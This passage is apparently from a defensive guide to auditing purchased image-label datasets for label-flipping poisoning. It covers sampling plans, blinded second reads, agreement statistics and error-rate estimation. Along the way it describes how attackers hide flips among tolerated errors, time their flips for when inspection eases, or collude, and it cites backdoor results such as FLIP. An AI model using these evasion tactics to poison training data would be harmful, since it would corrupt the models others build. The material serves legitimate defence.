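Acceptance sampling is a poor test for poisoning, because an attacker can hide false labels among the tolerated errors. An acceptable rate of 1% allows 500 false labels in the purchased set, and Jha and colleagues reached 87.2% success with that many. If the images have an ordinary error rate of 0.5% and someone adds 300 flips, the total error rate is 1.1%, and the dataset would still pass the 600-reading plan about 98% of the time.

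A large sample doesn't help if the audit tolerates too many errors. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has inspectors check at least 4,000 random items of each type of training data by hand and requires 96% of them to pass. The inspectors look for illegal or "unhealthy" content, not wrong labels. If a buyer applied the same rule to labels, checking 4,000 items would almost certainly turn up some flips even at a poison rate of 0.1%. But the rule allows 160 failures in a sample of that size, and a dataset with 3% of its labels flipped would produce only about 120, so it would nearly always pass.

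### Assumptions an attacker can break

Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that every label has the same small chance of being wrong. Flips in a planned attack aren't independent, because the attacker chooses them together.

The formula for finding at least one flip still holds if the auditor picks individual images at random from the whole dataset, wherever the $M$ flips are and however they got there. The assumption matters when the auditor reads images in groups, or draws conclusions about one part of the dataset from another. Suppose one of the 25 annotators flipped 200 labels. An auditor who picked one annotator at random and read all 2,000 of that person's images would have a 4% chance of picking the culprit. If the auditor instead drew 2,000 images at random from the whole dataset, the chance of including at least one flip would be over 99.9%.

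Conclusions about later batches are risky for the same reason. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a survey of quality control, describes how projects can inspect a smaller share of each batch once the annotation process has stabilised. That makes sense if annotators' mistakes stay roughly constant or decline with practice, but an attacker can label honestly until fewer items are being inspected.

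Acceptance sampling also gives every error the same weight. That is reasonable for measuring an ordinary error rate, but 1,500 flips chosen by FLIP produced a nearly perfect backdoor, while 1,500 random truck-to-deer flips probably produced none. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit method that accounts for such differences. It chooses what an expert should read next by predicting which labels the expert would correct and how much each correction would change a final score. Its motivating example is biodiversity credits, where wrong labels change how much someone is paid. An auditor using the method against backdoors would need a score other than ordinary test accuracy.

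The sample must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which images the company will check can avoid tampering with them. The company should draw the sample only after taking its final copy of the label file, using random numbers that nobody at the vendor could have known. If it draws the sample earlier, someone with access to the file can still change labels outside the sample.

Aslam and colleagues assume that checking an item always gives the right answer, although they acknowledge that real checks are noisier. Recounts of machine-read ballots in New Hampshire typically differed from the first count by 0.5% to 1%, so tampering on that scale could pass as normal, and ordinary label errors can hide an attacker's label changes in the same way.

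### When to sample by class, annotator or batch

An auditor can divide the dataset into groups and draw a random sample from each, but this alone hardly changes the total number of items to read, even when the flips are concentrated in one group. Suppose an attacker has put 50 false labels among the 5,000 images marked "deer". Finding at least one with 95% probability takes a random sample of 290 images from that class. An auditor who doesn't know which class to suspect would have to read 290 from each of the ten classes, or 2,900 in total. A random sample of the whole dataset would take 2,910.

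Sampling by class saves work when the company knows which class matters. If the most damaging mistake would be classifying something else as a deer, the company can check 290 images labelled "deer" and fewer from the other classes. It should group the images by their recorded label, so that a truck relabelled "deer" is included in the "deer" group.

The company may instead want to conclude that every class has a poison rate below 1%. With ten tests, each with a 5% chance of missing a bad class, the risk of at least one mistake can be much higher than 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which plans sample sizes for a different kind of machine-learning audit, divides the allowed risk among the tests. For ten tests, $\ln(1/0.05)$ in the sample-size formula becomes $\ln(10/0.05)$, which raises that term from 3.0 to 5.3. Each class then needs about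 500 readings instead of 290.

Sampling by annotator is worthwhile when the company suspects individuals or wants to be able to clear them. To catch someone who flipped 10% of their 2,000 labels, it has to check 29 of that person's images, or 725 for all 25 annotators. A random sample of about 740 from the whole set would be just as likely to include one of the flips, but it might contain 20 images from one annotator and 40 from another, so the company would know less about some people than others. Sampling by annotator doesn't help much against someone who changed the assembled file, because those flips will be spread over many annotators' work.

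If the company only wants to make sure the audit covers everybody, it can use a procedure that Aslam and colleagues designed for a proposed law requiring officials to audit at least one precinct in every county. The auditor reads one random item from each group and draws the rest of the sample from all the remaining items. When the groups are of similar size, this adds almost nothing to the sample size.

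They give similar advice for items that someone has picked by hand, such as precincts chosen by a losing candidate. The auditor should check those first, then draw a random sample from the rest without making it smaller to account for the items already checked. An expert who wants to look at suspicious images can do the same. Those images shouldn't count towards an estimate of the overall error rate, because they don't represent the dataset.

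Sampling each batch as it arrives lets the company stop a bad vendor early, but it takes much more work. Finding a 1% poison rate takes 290 readings in a batch of 5,000 and 298 in the whole set of 50,000, so checking all ten batches to the same standard takes nearly ten times as many readings as checking the whole set once. The Chinese standard requires sampling every batch of annotations made to teach a model new skills, and redoing the batch if the content is inaccurate, but it sets no sample size. For annotations meant to make a model safer, a second person has to approve every one. An earlier draft of a companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), from the same two Chinese agencies, would have voided a whole batch if more than 5% of its safety annotations broke the rules. Even a company that checks every batch should also sample the final file, because somebody could have changed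 labels after the batches passed.

### How often dataset builders check

Most published datasets come with far less checking than this. Klie and colleagues' 2023 survey covered 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which involved human annotation. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. About half reported how often annotators agreed, but annotators can agree on a false label if they collude or share a misunderstanding.

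The survey found 80 error rates, 64 of which came from reading only part of a dataset. The median sample was 200 items. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used a round number or a percentage. The survey covers only what the papers reported, so some dataset builders may have done checks they didn't mention. But it draws on leading conferences and popular datasets, so practice elsewhere is probably worse.

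By the Rule of Three, reading 200 items and finding no errors rules out only poison rates above about 1.5%. In the purchased set, that rate would mean 750 flips, more than enough for a working backdoor. Klie and colleagues recommend reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. They chose that number to estimate ordinary error rates with reasonable precision, but it is also about how many items perfect readers would need to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 flips in 50,000.

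Their main warning about small samples is TACRED, a dataset that records relationships between people, organisations and other things mentioned in text, but sample size can't explain why its error rate was underestimated. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found 23.9%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, give or take 15, but the creators found about 20. They must have missed most of the errors, judged the labels by a more lenient standard or chosen an unrepresentative sample. Checking 3,000 items in the same way would probably have given them a similar estimate.

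## How to run a blinded second read

The result of an audit depends on how many items the readers check, what they can see while they work, and whether they work alone. In a blinded second read, they label the items afresh without knowing the existing label, who assigned it or why the company is checking.

### The procedure

1. The company draws the sample itself, so that the supplier can't prepare for it, and picks readers who have no connection with the supplier. A supplier who chose the readers could choose lenient ones.
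2. Someone who won't be reading any items removes the labels, the annotators' names and any hint of what the company suspects. File names such as "deer_0412", folders sorted by class and the order of the images can all give a label away. This step keeps readers from leaning towards the label on file, deferring to a respected annotator or finding the fault they expect.
3. The same person mixes in items whose true class is already certain. Some are clean controls, with the correct label on file, and others are seeded flips, with a false one. Without them, a result of "no errors" could mean either good data or careless readers.
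4. Two readers label every item separately. With only one reader, nobody would notice that reader's mistakes, and readers who confer can talk each other into the same mistake.
5. A third reader, or the two readers in discussion, settles each disagreement, still without seeing the label on file. If they could see it, they might use it to break the tie, and a false label would survive whenever one reader happened to share it.
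6. The company locks the results and only then compares them with the labels on file, so that nobody can revise an answer to fit.

### Labelling afresh or confirming a label

It is easier to show readers each label and ask whether it is correct. The META-SIFT annotators worked this way and still caught 92% of flipped labels, so seeing the label doesn't stop readers from judging a plain picture of a truck well. The label is more likely to sway them on harder items, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring.

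In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted and asked whether it was correct. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot.

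Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the difficulty of the table. But it did test the form's design by requiring some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. The difference was small, but it suggests that a form shouldn't require extra work only from readers who dispute a label. When readers label afresh, agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort.

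Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag quotations from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination with themes from a fixed list, five people to a quotation. One group saw no suggestions, while others saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had suggested. When people could see the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, and the share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The suggestions didn't make the crowdworkers faster. Choosing themes requires interpretation, so these figures are a better guide to preference labels than to image labels such as "truck" or "deer".

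Wrong suggestions can sway experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

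Those drops overstate the harm compared with reading unaided, since the correct suggestions probably helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where false AI alarms cut the share of scans rated "unremarkable" from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but left it at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

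Displayed labels can also help. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 study in which people either corrected a program's grammatical tags or tagged the text from scratch. Those who corrected the program agreed more with one another, and their tags were also better when judged against a separate annotation. This supports using suggestions to produce labels if most of the suggestions are right, but the purpose of an audit is to check whether the displayed label is right.

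*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that, in one of the two fields it studied, experts who had worked with suggestions stayed biased after the suggestions stopped. Anyone who has already seen the labels on file is therefore a poor choice for the second read.

### Evidence from breast screening

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, while others don't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices in data on 1,119,191 women.

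Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a first reader's recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% of the time when they couldn't. Among all women, the two readers disagreed on 33.0% of the first reader's recalls without blinding and 38.6% with it. Blinding made no difference when the first reader had not recalled the woman, so seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall.

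Every disagreement went to adjudication, so a second reader who went along with a mistaken recall prevented a review that might have corrected it. After blinded reading, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% after unblinded reading, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women was about the same. Differences between the centres may explain some of the gap. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and blinding can't have caused that because the first reader has no earlier decision to see.

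Blinding may help more when nobody adjudicates disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of cancer screening without adjudication, in which blinded double reading caught 83% of cancers and unblinded double reading caught 76%. Blinded reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

The first reader's identity can also influence the second reader. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 cases from a Scottish screening service where second readers could choose to see the first reader's name and opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. The researchers found no harm to the service's results, but an auditor who knows that a senior colleague assigned a label may be slow to dispute it, so the procedure also hides who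 assigned each label.

One experiment supports telling readers more. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review first opinions that came from either a colleague or an AI system. The odds that they corrected a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI system. Disclosing the source raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. However, all four radiologists could see the first opinion in every case, and overall they left 233 of 446 first-reader errors in place. Knowing the source may well help someone reviewing an existing answer, but that benefit doesn't apply to a reader who labels afresh without seeing one.

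### Seeded flips and clean controls

In a blinded read, a seeded flip looks like any other item because the reader can't see the false label in the file. The reader catches the flip by giving the item any other label.

Suppose a reader calls 90% of dogs "dog", 8% "cat" and 2% something else. If the file wrongly lists a dog as a cat, this reader will catch the flip 92% of the time. If the file lists the dog as a truck, the reader will catch the flip at least 98% of the time. The reader will also raise a false alarm on 10% of the dogs that the file lists correctly. Sensitivity therefore depends on which classes the attacker swaps, so the seeded flips should include the swaps the company most fears.

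Blinding should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because readers are naming what they see instead of hunting for something rare.

The number of seeded flips limits how precisely the company can measure sensitivity. If readers catch 46 of 50, the estimate is 92%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 81% to 98%. Catching 184 of 200 narrows that range to between 87% and 95%.

Good seeds are hard to find when the company has no trusted data. It can photograph new objects, though readers may notice if the pictures look different from the rest. It can also use items on which many people have already agreed. Schroeder and colleagues added two check questions to each batch of 20 quotations, chosen from items on which nearly all of 15 to 20 earlier annotators had agreed, and the failure rate was still 11.6%. Such easy checks can reveal inattentive readers, but they will overstate how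 well readers do on difficult items.

After the audit, the company has to remove the seeded items from its error counts and keep the false labels out of the training set.

### Cohen's kappa

Two readers will agree on some items by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

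$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two readers each sort 1,000 items into "abnormal" and "normal".

| | Reader B: abnormal | Reader B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: abnormal | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Reader A: normal | 30 | 860 | 890 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 items, so $p_o = 0.94$. Each calls 11% of the items abnormal and 89% normal. If they had handed out those answers at random, both would have said "abnormal" for $0.11 \times 0.11 = 1.21\%$ of items and "normal" for $0.89 \times 0.89 = 79.21\%$. Adding these gives $p_e = 0.8042$, and

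$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.8042}{1 - 0.8042} = 0.69.$$

The same 94% agreement can produce a very different kappa. With ten equally common classes, as in the purchased set, chance agreement is only 10%, and kappa would be 0.93. When abnormal findings are rare, kappa can be low even though the readers almost always agree. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, two readers agreed on 96.57% of X-rays about whether the middle of the chest looked abnormal. Chance alone would have produced 95.15% agreement, so kappa was 0.30. An auditor who quotes a kappa should therefore also give the table of counts.

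### How well medical experts agree

Medicine has the most evidence on how often qualified people disagree about the same image. In *Inter-rater agreement in the assessment of abnormal chest X-ray findings for tuberculosis* (Sakurada, Hang and colleagues, 2012), two Japanese and two Vietnamese doctors read 258 chest X-rays without seeing one another's answers. Kappa for whether the lung tissue was abnormal ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 across the six pairs of doctors. The X-rays were difficult to read, since tuberculosis could not be ruled out in any of them in an earlier survey.

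The lowest figure came from one Japanese and one Vietnamese reader, who agreed on 201 of 245 films. In all 44 disagreements, the Vietnamese reader called the film abnormal and the Japanese reader called it normal. Careless mistakes would have gone both ways, so the two were probably applying different standards. In discussions afterwards, the four readers found they had defined some findings differently. For example, the Vietnamese readers counted a cloudy patch as an "infiltrate" only if it was fairly uniform and more than 10 mm across, while the Japanese readers included groups of smaller patches. They had practised together on 20 films beforehand without noticing this.

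Agreement between readers also depends on the question. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* measured agreement in two groups of children, using a statistic similar to kappa. The scores were 0.29 and 0.31 for whether an X-ray was consistent with tuberculosis, and 0.59 and 0.80 for simple fluid around the lungs, a more concrete finding. Auditors can expect better agreement if the instructions ask what the image shows and settle borderline cases in advance.

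*A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review much like a relabelling audit. Two blinded pathologists independently reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen training images of stomach cancer tissue. Kappa between their judgements and the labels on file was 0.82, which is "very good" by a common convention. But if that figure covers all eight tissue types in equal numbers, the pathologists disputed about 16% of the labels. Most of the errors were in types of tissue that blend into one another. The researchers corrected or excluded the images by rules they had set beforehand, so they couldn't decide case by case which errors to count.

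Adjudication can settle most disagreements. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, cite a study of chest X-rays in which adjudication raised agreement among radiologists from 41.8% to 96.8%. They also warn that a majority vote can overrule the one reader who notices a difficult but critical finding. Readers who reach agreement can still be wrong, since a junior reader may defer to a senior one. The company should keep both original answers, and the adjudicator shouldn't know who gave them.

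Two readers who often disagree also create more work for the adjudicator. In the Scottish data, a pair with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to adjudication than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

### Estimating the errors that both readers missed

A second reader finds errors that the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82. Auditors can also use the overlap between two readers to estimate how many errors both missed.

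Suppose that, after adjudication, reader A has found 60 confirmed label errors and reader B has found 50, with 40 in common. Together they have found $60 + 50 - 40 = 70$ different errors. Reader B caught 40 of A's 60, or two-thirds. If B catches two-thirds of all errors, then B's 50 are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75,$$

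where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers that each reader found and $m$ is the number that both found. About five errors remain unseen. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate of 75 has a standard error of about 3, so the number unseen could plausibly be anywhere from none to 11. It also covers only the items in the sample, not the whole dataset.

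The calculation assumes that B is as likely to catch an error that A missed as one that A caught. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 100 false labels, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard. Two readers work independently, and each catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each finds $45 + 15 = 60$ errors, and on average they have $40.5 + 4.5 = 45$ in common. The formula gives $60 \times 60 / 45 = 80$ errors in total. The readers have found 75 between them, so the company would conclude that about five remained, when the true number is 25.

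In the extreme case, the image lacks the information needed to label it correctly. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews research on dental X-rays. In one study, two specialists who couldn't see each other's answers disagreed on 22% of teeth in 1,717 X-rays, with a kappa of 0.56. A larger problem is that, in cadaver research, a single digital X-ray revealed only about 27% of the diseased areas confirmed by tissue examination. Two readers of the same X-ray will both miss most of the rest, whether or not they are blinded. Finding those areas takes another source of information, such as a three-dimensional scan, which revealed 89%. For an image 32 pixels wide, that source might be the original photograph.

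Seeded flips can partially check the estimate. If the company planted 100 flips and the formula, applied only to those, gives 80, the readers are missing the same items, and the estimate for the real errors is probably too low as well. The check works only if the seeded flips are as hard to spot as the real errors.

### Readers who use the same AI assistant

Two people aren't independent if the same software suggests answers to both, even if they work in separate rooms. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have seen the same suggestions, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions raise measured agreement whether or not the suggestions are right.

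A mammography experiment shows how large the effect on missed errors could be. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten experienced readers from the British screening programme. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers first worked unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers the tool failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images slightly less closely. If two readers missed these cancers independently at those rates, both would miss the same 8% of them unaided and the same 37% with the tool.

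The two-reader estimate leaves out false labels that both readers accept from an assistant. Suppose a dataset has 100 false labels, and the assistant suggests the same false label for 40 of them, which both readers accept. If each reader independently catches 90% of the other 60, each will find 54, and about 49 of those will be the same. The formula then gives a total of 60, so the company would think it had found nearly all the false labels. An assistant trained on the purchased dataset would be especially dangerous, because it may have learned the attacker's false labels. Readers should label without any assistant, at least until both sets of answers are locked.

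Neither kappa nor the two-reader estimate can detect clean-label poisoning, because a poisoned image counts as an agreement in the kappa table and adds nothing to $n_A$, $n_B$ or $m$. The estimate in the earlier example would still be 75 errors if the sample also contained 25 or 250 clean-label poisons.

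## How to tell an attack from ordinary label error

A relabelling audit produces a count of labels that the experts dispute. Some of these disputes are the experts' own mistakes. Most of the others are probably ordinary label errors, and a few may be deliberate flips. The count alone is seldom enough to tell an attack from ordinary error, because many datasets contain more ordinary errors than an attack would add. Knowing who made the errors and which classes they involve usually helps more.

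### How much ordinary error to expect

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates how many labels are wrong in ten widely used datasets. Software flagged labels that were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged labels was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. CIFAR-10 had 0.54% and ImageNet 5.83%. These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the software didn't flag.

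More thorough checks have found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues used trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, so an honest annotator could easily choose a different label from the original.

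The error rate also depends on who does the relabelling. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new ImageNet labels with a relabelling from 2020. It found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to one and 15.7% according to the other, and that the two agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images. The paper put the error rate at 0.8% for CIFAR-10, where about 50 people had voted on each test image.

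A purchased dataset of simple objects might therefore have an error rate below 1%, while one with many similar classes could exceed 10%. Error rates for text can be even higher. Klie and colleagues' survey of annotation quality cites an estimate of up to 30% for GoEmotions, in which annotators labelled the emotions expressed in short texts.

### Correcting for the readers' mistakes

If readers flag 12% of the labels, the error rate is not 12%, because they also flag some correct labels and miss some wrong ones. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $s$ the readers' sensitivity and $f$ their false alarm rate. The share of labels they flag is

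$$q = s\,e + f\,(1-e), \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the sensitivity of 91.67% and false alarm rate of 9.13% from the META-SIFT study,

$$e = \frac{0.12-0.0913}{0.9167-0.0913} \approx 3.5\%.$$

Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

The correction is accurate only if the rates used in it are accurate. If rare errors had made the readers more reluctant to flag anything, their sensitivity might be 70% and their false alarm rate 1.4%, as in the earlier example based on the radiologists. The same 12% flag rate would then imply an error rate of about 15%. The company therefore has to measure both rates in its own audit, using seeded flips and clean controls.

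Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate when the rates are themselves estimates. For $n$ audited items, $m$ seeded flips and $r$ clean controls, it is

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{s(1-s)\,e^2}{m} + \frac{f(1-f)(1-e)^2}{r}\right].$$

Suppose the company audits 1,000 items. If it knew both rates exactly, the estimate of 3.5% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If it instead measured them on 100 seeded flips and 200 clean controls, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the data would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from zero to more than 8%. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from the clean controls. Using 1,000 clean controls would cut the standard error to 1.6 points, while adding seeded flips would hardly change it.

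The formula can also give a negative error rate. If readers flagged 8% of the labels, the estimate would be −1.4%, which means the assumed false alarm rate was too high or the sample was unusually clean. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates occur often.

A company that can establish the true label for a random part of its sample has better options than Rogan-Gladen. One is to take the average gap between the readers' answers and the true labels in that small checked part, and subtract it from the readers' overall figure. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is more precise in large samples. They studied language models as judges, but the mathematics is the same for human readers.

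When label errors are rare and false alarms are common, the checked sample may be nearly enough by itself to estimate the error rate. If two readers and an adjudicator settle the labels of 200 random items, and 3.5% of labels are wrong, the estimate from those items has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the same 200 items to correct 1,000 single reads with the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Even the best weighted combination of the two estimates only reduces the standard error from 1.3 to 1.2 points.

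### When the total is too high

Suppose the company knows that 3% of this vendor's labels are normally wrong, and that its readers make no mistakes. It wants at most a 5% chance of raising the alarm over an honest dataset (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real excess (the power). To tell a background rate $p_0$ from a higher total $p_1$, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

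reads.

| Total error rate | Flips added to 50,000 labels | Reads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,500 | 257 |
| 4% | 500 | 1,985 |
| 3.6% | 300 | about 5,300 |
| 3.1% | 50 | about 182,000 |

The last figure is more than three times the size of the dataset. Even a perfect count of the errors in all 50,000 labels wouldn't show whether an attacker had flipped 50 of them, because honest annotators with a 3% error rate would make 1,500 mistakes, give or take about 75.

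A cleaner dataset makes an attack easier to detect. If the background label error rate were 0.8%, as in CIFAR-10, readers would need about 1,700 reads to notice 300 flips, instead of 5,300. That is still about three times the roughly 540 reads that good readers need to come across at least one flip.

The company rarely knows the background error rate. The two ImageNet relabellings differed by 4.6 points, more than the 3 points that 1,500 flips would add. A published error rate is therefore a poor baseline, since different readers produced it under different rules. An earlier delivery from the same vendor is a better baseline, but only if the same readers audit both deliveries and nobody tampered with the earlier one.

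### Where the errors fall

Comparing parts of the dataset with one another requires no outside baseline. If one annotator made all 1,500 flips, 75% of that person's 2,000 labels would be wrong, and reading a handful of the images would reveal it. If five annotators shared the flips equally, 15% of each person's labels would be wrong. Reading 19 images from each annotator would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of that person's flips.

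Finding one wrong label doesn't identify a culprit. An honest annotator with a 3% error rate has a 44% chance of at least one wrong label in 19 reads. The company needs enough reads to see a difference in error rates, and it has to allow for the number of annotators it is comparing. If it tested 25 honest annotators, each with a 5% chance of being falsely accused, it would have a 72% chance of accusing at least one.

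The Bonferroni correction, applied here as when sampling by class, divides the 5% among the 25 annotators, leaving 0.2% for each. With 50 reads per person (1,250 in all), the company could investigate anyone with seven or more wrong labels. An honest annotator with a 3% error rate would have that many in fewer than one in 1,000 audits. Each of the five culprits, who also make ordinary errors, would have that many about 80% of the time.

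The same method works for batches, weeks and pairs of classes, but every grouping adds tests. Ten classes make 90 pairs if each direction is counted separately, so the limit for each pair would be 0.06%. The company should decide which groupings to test before it looks at the errors. If someone notices an unexpected pattern later, a fresh sample can test it fairly.

If somebody has changed the assembled file, the most useful evidence is which pairs of classes are confused, because 1,500 flips spread over 25 annotators would add only 60 errors to each person's work. FLIP's truck-to-deer attack would make about a fifth of the "deer" labels wrong, so rechecking 50 images from that class would turn up about ten false labels, mostly on trucks. Ordinary errors rarely confuse classes as different as trucks and deer. Northcutt and colleagues point out that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger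 as a cheetah than as a CD player.

An attack that relabels dogs as cats is harder to recognise, since honest annotators confuse those animals too. The direction of the errors may help, because honest confusion should usually produce errors in both directions, while almost every false label in the dog-to-cat attack was "cat". But an honest annotator can also favour one label, and an attacker can add flips in the other direction.

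The company can also ask the vendor for the labels each annotator originally submitted. A program can compare these with the delivered file in seconds, and any unexplained difference shows that somebody changed a label after the annotator submitted it. A vendor that made the changes itself could alter both files, so a match is only weak evidence that the labels weren't changed.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

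When several people have labelled the same items, a statistical model can estimate the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, the standard one, gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix. Its entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $k$ when the true class is $t$. The model assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the true class.

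The calculation usually starts from a majority vote and then alternates between two steps. Given the current matrices and the share $\pi_t$ of items in each class, the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer. The other step recalculates each matrix from these probabilities, by taking the share of class-$t$ items to which the annotator gave each answer. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

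Suppose trucks and deer are equally common, annotator A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A labels a picture "truck", while B and C label it "deer". A majority vote gives "deer", but the model gives an 89% probability that the picture shows a truck, because the probability of getting these three labels is $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ for a truck and $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$ for a deer.

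For an auditor, the matrices are more useful than overall accuracy. An annotator who flips only trucks may be right 95% of the time, but the matrix will show a large entry for trucks labelled "deer". Estimating a matrix requires many shared items, though, and the purchased set has only one label per image, so the only overlap comes from the audit. Fifty audited images per annotator would include about five from each class.

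Collusion breaks the model's assumption of independent errors. If three of the five people who label a truck have agreed to call it a deer, the model may accept "deer" and mark the two honest annotators as unreliable. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found that an attack by only 10% of the workers badly distorted the combined sentiment scores for texts, even though the method that combined them was designed to resolve conflicting answers.

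In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) look for colluders by measuring how often pairs of annotators agree. If honest annotators follow the Dawid-Skene model, their agreement rates fit a simple mathematical structure that colluders' rates generally break. The algorithm uses this difference to split the annotators into two groups. To identify the honest group, it then needs either one trusted annotator or the assumption that most annotators are honest. The theory also requires more than $K^2$ honest annotators for $K$ classes, which means at least five for two classes and at least 101 for ten. The purchased set had only 25 annotators in total.

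### Innocent patterns

Honest work also produces clusters of errors. Volkov and colleagues describe several causes from their own project. They revised their guidelines and class definitions repeatedly as annotators found new kinds of doubtful case, so early and late labels could follow different rules. The annotators shared a table of definitions, and a mistake in one definition would affect every image of that class. They were Europeans without expertise in wildlife, and some classes, such as the abaya (a loose robe), were unfamiliar to them. Klie and colleagues note that labels can also drift over time because annotators get tired or distracted.

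| Where errors cluster | Possible innocent cause | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
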